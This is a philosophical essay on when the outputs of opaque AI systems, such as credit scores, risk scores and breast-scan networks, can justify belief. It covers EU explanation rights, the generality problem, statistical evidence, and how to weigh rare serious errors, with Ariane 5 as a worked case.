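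*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the Court's answer of 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law may not exclude her right of access as a rule just because a trade secret is at stake.

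Much of this is possible with an opaque model. To find out whether different data would have changed a customer's result, the company can alter the data, run the model again and compare the two decisions. It doesn't need to know how the model works. Rodríguez could have learned what he wanted in the same way, if someone had corrected the wrong answer and run COMPAS again.

Describing the "principles actually applied" may be harder. If the score is a weighted sum, the company can say in plain words which data raise it and which lower it. This may be impossible for a large neural network, though explanation tools may help if they work well enough. A company that can't meet the requirement may have to use a simpler model for such decisions.

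The EU's AI Act requires both accuracy and explanation, in separate articles. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires assurance. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions for use must state that level. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives individuals a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the organisation give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's inner workings.

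Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit. Software that reads breast scans normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it falls under Annex III. So once the rules apply, both the loan applicant and the woman with the scan will be able to expect an accurate system under the Act, but only the applicant will be able to demand an explanation. This roughly matches the difference between exercising power over people and offering them a service.

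Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the old and new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and other requirements, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
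| The same requirements, medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so the right appears to have existed since August. It may have little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for now, but a court might read it more generously. The Austrian customer's right comes from the GDPR and doesn't depend on any of these dates.

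### Appeals without an explanation of the model

A bank that can't explain its model could instead offer applicants a right of appeal. An independent reviewer would reconsider the case, hear from the applicant and overrule the model if necessary. The reviewer wouldn't have to know why the model refused her, because he would be making a new decision.

This could correct many mistakes, but it works much better if applicants know what data the bank used. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, and its reviewers have time for 1,000 appeals. If the people who appeal are a random selection, the reviewers can expect to see

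1,000 × 500 / 10,000 = 50

of the wrongly refused. Now suppose the bank sends everyone the data it used, and 300 of the wrongly refused spot an error and appeal. If the other 700 appeals come at random from the remaining 9,700 people, of whom 200 were wrongly refused, the reviewers can expect to see about 300 + 14 = 314. The same amount of reviewing then reaches six times as many of the people it is meant for. (People whom the bank has wrongly refused often suspect as much, so the real difference would probably be smaller.)

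BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, makes a similar point about complaints to regulators. BEUC argues that a right to complain is ineffective if people lack the information to use it, and that consumers should be able to get an explanation before they complain. It cites a 2023 judgment about a Belgian man who had failed to get a security clearance because of records that he had attended demonstrations. He couldn't inspect the police records himself, so a supervisory body checked them for him and told him only that it had made the necessary checks. The Court of Justice held that this answer was not enough and that he must be able to challenge it in court. BEUC quotes the Court's view that people should decide whether to sue "with full knowledge of the relevant facts".

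But the man needed to know what was in his file, which someone could tell him without explaining a model. The soldier who wants a loan also needs to know that her changes of address mattered. The bank can find this out by rerunning the model with different addresses. So people can often appeal without an explanation of the model, but they still need some explanation.

Appeals are less effective against faults that affect many people. If a score penalises everyone who sees several specialists, reviewers may correct it only for the few who appeal. They can reduce this problem by telling the developers which kinds of decision they overturn. Records of these decisions would also be evidence about the model's reliability, although the share of successful appeals is not an error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Appeals can also be too slow. A six-week appeal would not have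 helped Kathryn, who was in pain and needed a doctor to listen to her that day.

The reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with the model. If he looks at the score first and assumes it is probably right, the appeal adds very little, so it may be better for him to form a provisional view before seeing the score. But when the model is more accurate than he is, overruling it on the same evidence is more likely than not to make the decision worse. He has a much stronger case for overruling it when the applicant gives him relevant information that the model didn't use, as Kathryn could have done.

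A successful review would give the applicant someone who has to justify the decision to her. If the reviewer says that her income won't cover the repayments, he has to defend that reason, even though nobody knows whether the model used it. A parole board's position is harder because it is making a forecast, and its own reasons may be a worse guide to the future than the score. It can still explain why it detains people based on a forecast, and how high a risk it thinks justifies another year in prison. The people who made those choices can defend them to the prisoner without knowing anything about the model's weights.

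## From a reliable process to a single output

A parole board that uses a risk score can usually find out how often such scores have been right across thousands of prisoners, but it has to form a belief about one prisoner. Similarly, the radiologist may have excellent evidence that the network is right 95% of the time, but the single mark in front of her is either right or wrong.

*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that when developers cite a classifier's accuracy on held-out data as a reason to rely on its outputs, the aggregate figure can hide regions where individual predictions are unreliable. Durán and Formanek get from the process to the single case by assuming that a process reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. Their inference therefore depends heavily on which situations are similar.

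The objection is that a success rate belongs to a *type* of process, such as this network reading breast scans, but the reading of this woman's scan belongs to many types with different success rates. Unless something determines which type matters, reliabilism doesn't imply either that the radiologist's belief is justified or that it isn't.

### The generality problem

A belief can come from several processes that differ in reliability, and the generality problem is the question of which one settles whether the belief is justified. In the main example from Conee and Feldman, a woman with good eyesight looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She is obviously justified. Her belief came from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also came from identifying a maple by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable, and from identifying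 a tree's species through a solid obstruction, in this case the window, which is usually very unreliable.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for an answer. It has to follow a principle, because otherwise anyone could decide what verdict they want in each case and then pick a type that gives it. It has to give sensible verdicts. And it has to remain a form of reliabilism, so it can't define the relevant type as "belief based on adequate evidence".

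If the type is too broad, it includes both justified and unjustified beliefs. Glancing at a garden, for example, can justify the belief that there is a tree in it but not a belief about how many leaves the tree has. If the type is too narrow, it may contain only one case. Its success rate is then 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false, so a belief is justified if and only if it is true. Reliabilists can't accept this, because they want to allow that a justified belief can be false.

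Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, answers the single-case danger by treating reliability as a propensity, an idea Durán later adopted. A process that happens only once then isn't automatically perfect or worthless. This works well for people, whose performance varies, but less well for a network that always gives the same mark for the same image. If the type is "this network reading this image of this tissue", every imaginable repetition has the same result, so the propensity is again 1 or 0. Someone still has to specify how far the range of cases extends beyond the actual one.

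Judging a belief by a narrow type of process can give a bad verdict even when the type contains many cases. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who has decided, for no reason, that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Suppose that only elms have leaves with exactly 54 notches. Then the type "believing that a tree is an elm on seeing a leaf with 54 notches" is perfectly reliable, and his belief counts as no less justified than a botanist's. To criticise him, a reliabilist has to consider how his method performs on other leaves. Conee and Feldman reviewed the available proposals for choosing a type and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

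### One accuracy figure, several success rates

The problem isn't confined to trees and numerologists. Suppose testers try the network on 10,000 scans, of which 500 show women with breast implants:

| | Scans | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without implants | 9,500 | 9,310 | 98% |
| With implants | 500 | 190 | 38% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

If the radiologist's patient has implants, the 95% is a poor guide. On a yes-or-no question, 38% is worse than tossing a coin.

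It isn't clear what computational reliabilism implies here, and neither possible verdict is attractive. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, calls a process reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it for a task. If this means all the cases pooled together, the network is reliable, and the radiologist is justified in believing a mark that is probably wrong. If it means each kind of case separately, the network is unreliable, and she isn't justified in believing its marks on ordinary scans either, although 98% of those marks are right.

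We could instead use the success rate for the patient's group, but she belongs to many groups, so we would have to choose one. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) describes the same difficulty with statistics in court, where choosing a "reference class" for a person amounts to choosing which variables to take into account. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer scans, which makes its success rate less certain. Suppose ten of the 500 scans with implants came from an older scanner like the one at this hospital, and the network was right on eight of those. The observed success rate is 80%, but with only ten scans, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

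The success rate also depends on what the output was. Suppose a test for a disease has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it gives the right answer for 95% of people who have the disease and 95% of people who don't. If 1% of the people tested have it, then out of 10,000 people:

| Result | Have the disease | Don't have it | Share of results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95 | 495 | 16% |
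| Negative | 5 | 9,405 | 99.9% |

The test is right 95% of the time overall, but someone who believes a positive result will be wrong about five times out of six. The same effect made nearly all the face classifier's "criminal" verdicts wrong in the general population. But if a clinic gave the test only to people with symptoms, and 30% of them had the disease, 89% of the positive results would be right. Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that how common a condition is may depend on how we choose to define the population.

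### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman proposes keeping the type of process broad and restricting the cases we use to measure its reliability. He thinks most proposals for choosing a type don't help with AI, because they distinguish types by what goes on in the believer's mind. A user who believes every output of the system goes through the same mental steps each time, however hard the input is. All these beliefs therefore come from one type of process, and hardly any AI system is reliable if we count every possible input.

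Buijsman's evidence includes a 2019 experiment in which Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on vehicles in unusual positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with complete confidence when they were in normal positions. But it labelled a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned bus as a snowplough, and it was wrong for 97% of the possible poses. Buijsman thinks people can still be justified in believing the classifier when the bus is upright, and that its failures with overturned buses shouldn't count against it there.

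He restricts the range in two ways. One restriction concerns the content of the belief. If the system reports a hammer, we should count the cases in which it reports a hammer and those in which it ought to have done. The other concerns the input. We should count only inputs sufficiently like the actual one, allowing for plausible changes. As an example of how to measure likeness, Buijsman cites a formula that could compare two loan applications, *x* and *x′*:

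distance = sum over all variables k of |x_k − x′_k| / m_k

Here x_k is the value of variable *k* (age, say, or income) and m_k measures how much that variable usually differs between people. Dividing by m_k prevents a small difference in income from outweighing a large difference in age just because the income figures are bigger.

This gives sensible results in both worked examples. If scans with implants are unlike scans without them, the relevant success rate for a patient with implants is 38%. For a positive test result, we count the 590 positives and the five people whose disease the test missed, so the success rate is 95 out of 595, which is still about 16%.

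The range can't be too small, though. Someone who adds two numbers when asked to multiply them will get 2 × 2 right, and if we count only that problem, his method is perfectly reliable. So Buijsman requires a reasonably large range, chosen without regard to where the process succeeds. He also requires that the process not succeed by accident, but leaves the definition of an accident to future work.

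I think the more serious difficulty is about who can apply the rule.

Anyone can see that a picture of an overturned bus is unusual, but a model can also be unreliable on inputs that look ordinary. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classified faces by gender and found that it was right about 99% of the time for white men but as little as 65% for the group with the worst results. The gap appeared only when researchers compared the groups.

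Even a careful radiologist might not know which breast scans are similar in the way that matters. Of the two imaginary networks described earlier, one judged by the edge of the mass and the other by whether there was a metal marker on the skin. Two scans that differ only in the marker are practically the same case for the first network but opposite cases for the second. A formula that added up differences between pixels would treat the scans as nearly identical for either network. The right measure of similarity depends on what the network responds to, and its users don't know that.

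An externalist can reply that the rule determines when a belief is justified, whether or not the believer can apply it. This reply is consistent, but Durán and Formanek can't rely on it entirely, because they require people to have reasons for trusting their methods of checking. Somebody therefore has to find out where the network does badly, but testers can sort their results only by features they thought to record.

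A similar question is what period to count successes over. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, points out that reliabilists rarely say. Storm forecasts have improved with better instruments but could get worse if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Frise argues that every plausible choice of period has implausible consequences. A hospital would sensibly give most weight to recent scans from its current equipment, but that again leaves it with fewer cases to count.

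### Why statistics can't choose the type

Perhaps we could use the data to decide which groups matter. The philosopher James Beebe proposed something like this in 2004. We start with all cases where people solve the same kind of problem by the same method. We divide them by any factor that changes the success rate, until no further factor makes a difference. The relevant type is the broadest one that we can't divide further in this way. Implants change the network's success rate, so scans with implants form a separate type. We ignore the day of the week because it presumably has no effect on the success rate.

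Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose we divide the 9,500 ordinary scans into those the network got right and those it got wrong. The success rates differ (100% and 0%), so Beebe's procedure requires this division. It requires the same division of any type that contains both true and false beliefs. The procedure therefore either never arrives at a type or arrives at one in which the beliefs are all true or all false (strictly, all but a negligible share). In the second case, "reliable" just means "true", which is the single-case problem again.

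Ignoring small differences doesn't help. Suppose we divide a type only when doing so changes the success rate by at least *k*, where *k* is less than 0.5. If the type's success rate is *r*, the cases it got right have a success rate of 1, which differs from *r* by 1 − *r*, and the cases it got wrong have a success rate of 0, which differs from *r* by *r*. At least one of these differences is 0.5 or more, so we still have to divide the type.

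A better repair is to forbid factors that refer to whether the belief is true. Dutant and Olsson object with the example of a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is bad, but he will usually be right when he is near maples. Being near maples affects his success rate and doesn't obviously refer to the truth of his belief, so the repaired rule could count him as reliable there. Similarly, a network that marked almost every scan as cancerous would be right most of the time in a ward where almost every patient had cancer, and the rule would credit the network with a success rate that was due to the high rate of cancer there.

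People avoid such mistakes by using what they know about how a method works. A doctor knows that blur, unlike the colour of the patient's socks, makes a scan harder to read. This is a reasonable way to choose a type, but it isn't a statistical rule, and it helps least with a network whose method nobody understands.

### The inspector who doesn't look

Adler (2005) argues in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* that a high success rate would not be enough even if someone solved the generality problem. He imagines a factory in which exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. Two inspectors, Smith and Jones, each have a device for detecting defects. Smith ignores his, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 99.9% of the time. Jones tests each widget carefully, but because of occasional human error and interference she is right only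 99.7% of the time.

When Smith's manager threatens to fire him, Smith offers to bet on his own verdict each time he and Jones disagree. Out of a million widgets, Jones would reject 997 of the 1,000 defective ones and 2,997 of the good ones, so Smith would win about three bets in four.

Adler nevertheless thinks Jones can know that a widget is OK and Smith can't. If the widget were defective, Smith would still have stamped it, whereas Jones would almost certainly have rejected it. Smith's method also guarantees a mistake in every thousand, while Jones may get through a whole batch without one. Adler concludes that the share of true beliefs a method produces can't be what makes a belief justified or turns it into knowledge.

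The comparison is less damaging to reliabilism than it looks, because it lumps together Jones's two kinds of verdict. She passes 996,006 of the million widgets, and only three of those are defective. Her belief "this one is OK" is therefore right 99.9997% of the time, better than Smith's 99.9%. Her overall record is worse only because she rejects so many good widgets. (Adler calculates the same probability for a third inspector, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the known rate of defects, but he doesn't think it rescues the reliabilist.) Jones's figure depends on how we count by content. If we followed Buijsman and included the good widgets she ought to have passed, it would drop back to 99.7%. For this purpose it seems better to count only the beliefs she actually forms.

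But part of Adler's objection still holds. Smith's beliefs are right 99.9% of the time, so a reliabilist seems bound to call them justified, even though Smith never looks at a widget. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a similar problem with software. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its outputs have nothing to do with who is ill. Measuring the model's sensitivity would reveal the problem, just as checking how many defects Smith catches would reveal that he catches none. Hospitals should therefore check how well a system tells cases apart, as well as how often it is right.

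### Lottery odds or a witness's report

Courts face a version of this problem. Suppose a bus injures someone, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is an eyewitness who says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, observe that courts will readily rely on such a witness even if she is right only about 70% of the time. Now suppose there is no witness, but the company runs 90% of the buses in town. The bus is now more likely to be the company's, yet most people think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that evidence alone. Philosophers call this bare statistical evidence. In a criminal version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one refused to join in. Few people would convict a prisoner just for being in the yard.

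Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the claim had been false. If a red bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have reported a blue one, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 90% of the buses. Its market share is like the odds against winning a lottery, which are the same for every ticket, including the winning one.

Unlike the market share, the network's mark varies from scan to scan, but that may not make it more like the witness. A risk score also varies from person to person, and many people still think it is the wrong sort of evidence. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because COMPAS had rated him a high risk, and he argued that the score described people like him rather than him individually. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy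 of software-based judicial decisions*, agree that such scores are bare statistical evidence. They use a test from the philosopher Martin Smith, which evidence passes if we would need an explanation for the claim being false despite the evidence. If a man with a high score never reoffends, nothing needs explaining, because some people with high scores don't. If a video clearly shows a prisoner hitting a guard and he didn't do it, there must be an explanation, such as someone tampering with the film. Schmidt and colleagues think that the output of DNA-matching software can sometimes pass this test, even though it is expressed as a probability.

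Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish predictive evidence, such as a profile of the kind of person who commits a crime, from diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint the criminal left behind. COMPAS works from a profile, but a tumour leaves traces on a breast scan, and a network that responds to those traces works somewhat like a witness. If the tumour hadn't been there, the network would probably not have marked the spot.

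But a network can take a scan as its input and still rely on something closer to a profile. The network that detects metal markers would flag the scan of a healthy woman whose marker was covering a mole. Both networks were right 95% of the time at the first hospital, so we can't tell from their accuracy there which kind of evidence each one provides. Testers could find out by editing the tumour out of some images and the marker out of others, and seeing which change alters the output.

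Vandenburgh draws a stronger conclusion. He grants that reliable models can give us justified beliefs, but he thinks that trusting a model requires being in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He also thinks that knowledge requires a belief that couldn't easily have been false. A model that detects COVID-19 partly from the space above a patient's shoulders may therefore diagnose her correctly without giving her doctor knowledge. A reliabilist can accept this, since computational reliabilism is a theory of justification. She can also doubt that doctors need knowledge to believe something, let alone to order a biopsy. Still, a doctor who learned that the model had relied on the space above the shoulders would have good reason to look for other evidence.

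### Other fallible sources

The best reply for the reliabilist is that we trust every fallible source on statistical grounds. Chiao argues that we believe a witness who says she saw a blue bus because people are usually good at recognising buses, remembering them and reporting what they saw. A judge who considers a man's job and drug use when deciding on bail also relies on often untested generalisations about people with such jobs and habits. Similarly, the radiologist's colleagues trust her expert opinion largely because of her record.

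The reply also applies to tools such as LIME, because their explanations need a record of accuracy behind them too. If a success rate could never justify a belief about a single case, we would have to stop relying on testimony, expertise and explanation tools as well as the network. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, opposes the wholesale rejection of purely statistical evidence even in court, where DNA profiling has made it increasingly common. Some of the philosophers whom Dutant and Olsson discuss think the generality problem affects every theory of justification, because reliabilism's rivals also have to sort beliefs into types.

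This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks statistics can't justify believing a single output. The radiologist can be justified in believing a mark on an ordinary scan if she has good evidence that such marks on such scans are nearly always right. She can't decide what to do about it from the success rate alone, since that rate treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. She also still needs to know which success rate applies to this woman, and here human sources have an advantage. A lawyer can ask a witness how far away she was, whether it was dark and whether she was wearing her glasses. Each answer puts the witness's report into a narrower group, and we know enough about how people see to judge roughly how each answer affects her reliability. A colleague may also volunteer that the image was blurred and that she isn't sure.

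A network may give a confidence score with its mark, but someone has to check how often marks with that score are right, and the result is again an average over many scans. The hospital can test the network on other images, but it can't tell whether anything about this scan made it hard to read unless someone has already discovered what makes scans hard for this network.

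## Rare but serious errors

A success rate counts every mistake equally, however severe. Humphreys, who gave epistemic opacity its usual definition, thought this made reliabilism the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk he argued that people should balance how often a system is right against how severe its mistakes are. One egregious mistake can undermine the belief that the system knows what it is talking about, even if its success rate hardly changes. He called such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors.

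Durán, whose 2025 reply quotes the talk, gives the example of an algorithm that forensic experts use to match faces with suspects. Suppose it has been right in 9,990 of 10,000 cases and then identifies an innocent man as a murderer. Its success rate falls from 99.90% to 99.89%. A reliabilist who looks only at the rate has no reason to change her mind about the algorithm, but Humphreys thought she should stop calling it reliable.

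Humphreys gave no test for when an error is serious, and Durán leaves that judgement to the relevant community. An error can be serious because it does great harm or because it is absurd. Identifying the wrong man is very harmful but needn't be absurd, since two men can look alike. A bird-watcher who calls a bicycle a flycatcher harms nobody, but her friends may wonder whether she could ever identify birds. Humphreys's phrase about knowing what one is talking about fits absurd errors better than harmful ones.

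One absurd error can be strong evidence. Suppose that, given its record so far, there is a 1% chance that the face-matching algorithm has a hidden flaw. With the flaw it would make an absurd match once in 1,000 cases, and without it once in a million. If the next match is absurd, Bayes' rule gives

P(flaw | absurd match) = (0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

So a single case raises the probability of a flaw from 1% to 91%, although the success rate has barely changed. If a very long record without absurd matches had put the starting figure much lower than 1%, the error would matter less. A reliabilist can accept that one error matters this much if she treats reliability as a propensity, as Durán does in *Beyond Transparency*, because the error is evidence about cases the algorithm has not yet processed.

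### The loss of Ariane 5

Durán's main real-world example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number that was too large for the space the rocket's software allowed.

The rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one as a backup. Each unit calculated a quantity related to horizontal speed as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the quantity went above that range. The conversion failed, and the software shut the active unit down, as its specification required. The backup had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier.

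The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it had caused no such failure, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. They had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they thought these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to limit the computer's workload.

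Durán says the system had worked properly on Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5, so on a frequency view it was reliable until the rocket disintegrated. But the Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory. When engineers simulated whole flights, they used software models in place of the units. The system therefore had no record on that trajectory. When investigators later simulated the actual flight, the units' software failed again.

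The units would have failed every time on Ariane 5's trajectory, so Ariane 5 is a poor example of a reliable system that made one terrible mistake. The error looks rare only if the system is judged mostly on Ariane 4 flights. A reliabilist can therefore say that the system was never reliable for Ariane 5, although nobody knew it.

### Bad luck or a faulty indicator

Durán accepts that Humphreys's challenge is real and begins his reply by separating random errors from systematic ones. A random error, such as a one-off miscalculation, is sporadic and hard to reproduce. Durán compares it to the mistake of a student who understands the mathematics but gets one exam question wrong. He calls this "epistemic bad luck" and thinks it gives no reason to stop calling the algorithm reliable.

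Systematic errors have a lasting cause, which Durán looks for in the reliability indicators. An indicator may be inadequate, supporting reliability only in limited circumstances. For example, good results on uncovered faces are weak evidence of accuracy on faces in surgical masks. An indicator may also be incorrect, like the accuracy score of Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces. Or it may be missing, as when nobody checked whether NarxCare could distinguish a patient's prescriptions from her pets'.

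These categories can help guide an investigation, but they overlap. Durán describes the Ariane failure first as a miscalculation and then, in a footnote, as a case of incorrect indicators. It also fits his descriptions of an inadequate indicator, since the software's record came from a different rocket, and a missing one, since nobody ran the relevant test. Investigators also disagreed about the cause. The Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors in the software, while Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treated the failure as a system engineering problem.

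### Running the algorithm again

Durán proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions to tell whether a serious error is due to chance or a systematic fault. If independent runs produce the same error, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the error is probably systematic.

Rerunning a computation can distinguish a temporary hardware fault from a systematic error. But the network that reads breast scans gives the same output whenever it gets the same image, so if it misreads 500 scans out of 10,000, it will misread the same 500 on the next run. Nearly all its mistakes therefore count as systematic, whether they come from a flaw that affects thousands of women or from one very odd scan. The hospital needs to know how many other scans the network would misread for the same reason, and it can't learn this by running the same scan again.

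Some systems do vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models as agents, which carry out tasks such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. They ran every task five times and, where they could, turned off the setting that deliberately makes outputs vary. The agents still often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with

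consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs on which the agent completes a task. An agent that always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten scores 1. An agent that completes each task on 90% of its runs scores only 0.64, although both are right 90% of the time.

The second agent's failures are closer to what Durán calls random, but if anything they are worse, because its users can't learn which tasks to keep away from it. Suppose it deletes a customer's records on one run in ten. If the developers rerun the task after a deletion, nine times in ten the error won't recur. They might then conclude that they had been unlucky, when the system has a steady and unacceptable tendency to delete records.

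Durán concedes that people can't always repeat a run, and an exploded rocket is an obvious example. In a sense, though, Ariane 5 did include a repeat run, because two identical units processed the same flight and failed in the same way. The Inquiry Board criticised the rocket's designers for concentrating on random failures. A backup protects against a broken part but not against a design error that it shares. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that developers may avoid answering for the harm if they can treat individual errors as inevitable.

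### When conditions change

Durán's second device deals with inadequate indicators. An indicator supports reliability in a new context only if the methods and standards behind it are also reliable there. If a face-recognition system measures the distances between eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, border guards should suspend their trust in it when travellers start wearing masks. They can trust it again when the masks come off, or when developers replace the method with one that also works on covered faces. Durán compares this to eyesight, which can be reliable for recognising a barn on a clear day but not in fog.

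This is sensible, and it explains why people needn't permanently abandon a system that failed in an unusual context. But somebody has to notice that the context has changed in a way that matters. Border guards can see masks, but the Ariane engineers, who knew that their new rocket would follow a different path, did not realise that this affected a leftover calculation. The Inquiry Board thought the makers of critical equipment should have to state its limits, which would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. This is much harder to do for a trained network, because its developers may not know its limits.

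### When better evidence turns up

Durán proposes an "anti-defeat clause" for incorrect indicators. A person may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one available to her would lead her to give up the belief it supported. Philosophers call evidence that removes a belief's justification a defeater. Since a third indicator could defeat the better one, Durán adds that the better one must remain undefeated.

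He applies the clause to the classifier of "criminal" faces, arguing that someone who relies on measurements of eyes, nose and mouth should replace them with an indicator that excludes facial traits and draws on theories of crime. But a classifier that takes only photographs of faces has no input left once its users exclude facial traits. The clause correctly requires people to stop believing the classifier's outputs, as Humphreys wanted, but it doesn't keep the algorithm reliable.

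It is also unclear when a defeater is "available". Before Ariane 5 launched, engineers could have fed simulated flight signals into the units on the ground, and the Inquiry Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. If the result of a test that nobody ran counts as available, the engineers were never justified. If it doesn't, they were justified until the rocket failed, and applying the clause before launch would not have alerted them to the problem.

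Defeaters pose a wider problem for reliabilists, because they seem to matter even when the process behind a belief is reliable. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) argues that reliabilists can solve this problem with a flexible account of which beliefs count as similar. It finds a related problem much harder, because the account is too generous to people who learn excellent evidence for an otherwise unjustified belief but ignore it. An example is a radiologist who has read a good validation study but believes the network because she likes its logo.

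### Bringing people back in

Durán's last proposal addresses missing indicators, which are hard to find because nobody has thought of them. He would give more weight to social scrutiny, so that a community's judgement can sometimes override the other indicators. In the NarxCare case, doctors could have checked the patient's history before treating the score as a sign of drug misuse.

This would probably have helped her, but it is a large concession. Durán himself calls it a partial return to a human-centred epistemology. He also recognises that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, so he limits the checks to critical cases. An alarming score is easy to identify as critical, but a scan with a missed cancer looks like thousands of others because the network leaves it unmarked. People would have to review many ordinary outputs to find such errors.

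They would also have to know when to overrule the system. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), it is difficult to establish whether the system or human experts are more reliable, so computational reliabilism can't yet settle their disagreements. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, which Durán co-wrote, proposes assessing the person and the system as a single process. It cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI often did better than people alone. On average, though, they did no better than whichever of the two was better alone, and on prediction tasks they did worse.

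So adding a human reviewer can lower a system's accuracy. It might still be worthwhile if the reviewer introduces small mistakes but catches the terrible ones. We can't use any of Durán's four devices to determine whether it is, because they deal with the causes of errors and not their severity, and the same kind of fault, such as a rounding error, can destroy a rocket or just make a decimal place wrong.

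### Weighting errors by cost

A more direct way to take severity into account is to give each kind of error a cost and calculate

average cost per case = sum over kinds of error of (probability of the error × its cost)

Suppose system A makes one very serious error in 1,000 cases, while system B makes ten minor ones:

| | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Cost of each error | Average cost per case |
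|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 units | 1 unit |
| System B | 99% | 10 | 10 units | 0.1 units |

System B makes ten times as many errors as System A but does a tenth of the total damage, so the less accurate system can be the better one. System A would be better only if its serious error did less than 100 units of damage.

Rabanser and colleagues use a similar calculation for agents that break a rule, for example by charging a customer the wrong amount. They multiply the frequency of violations by their average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On this scale A would score 0.001 and B, if its errors were of low severity, 0.0025. A would now look safer, because the scale treats a severe error as only four times as bad as a minor one. The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and patients, hospital managers and insurers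 may reasonably disagree about how much weight to give a missed cancer.

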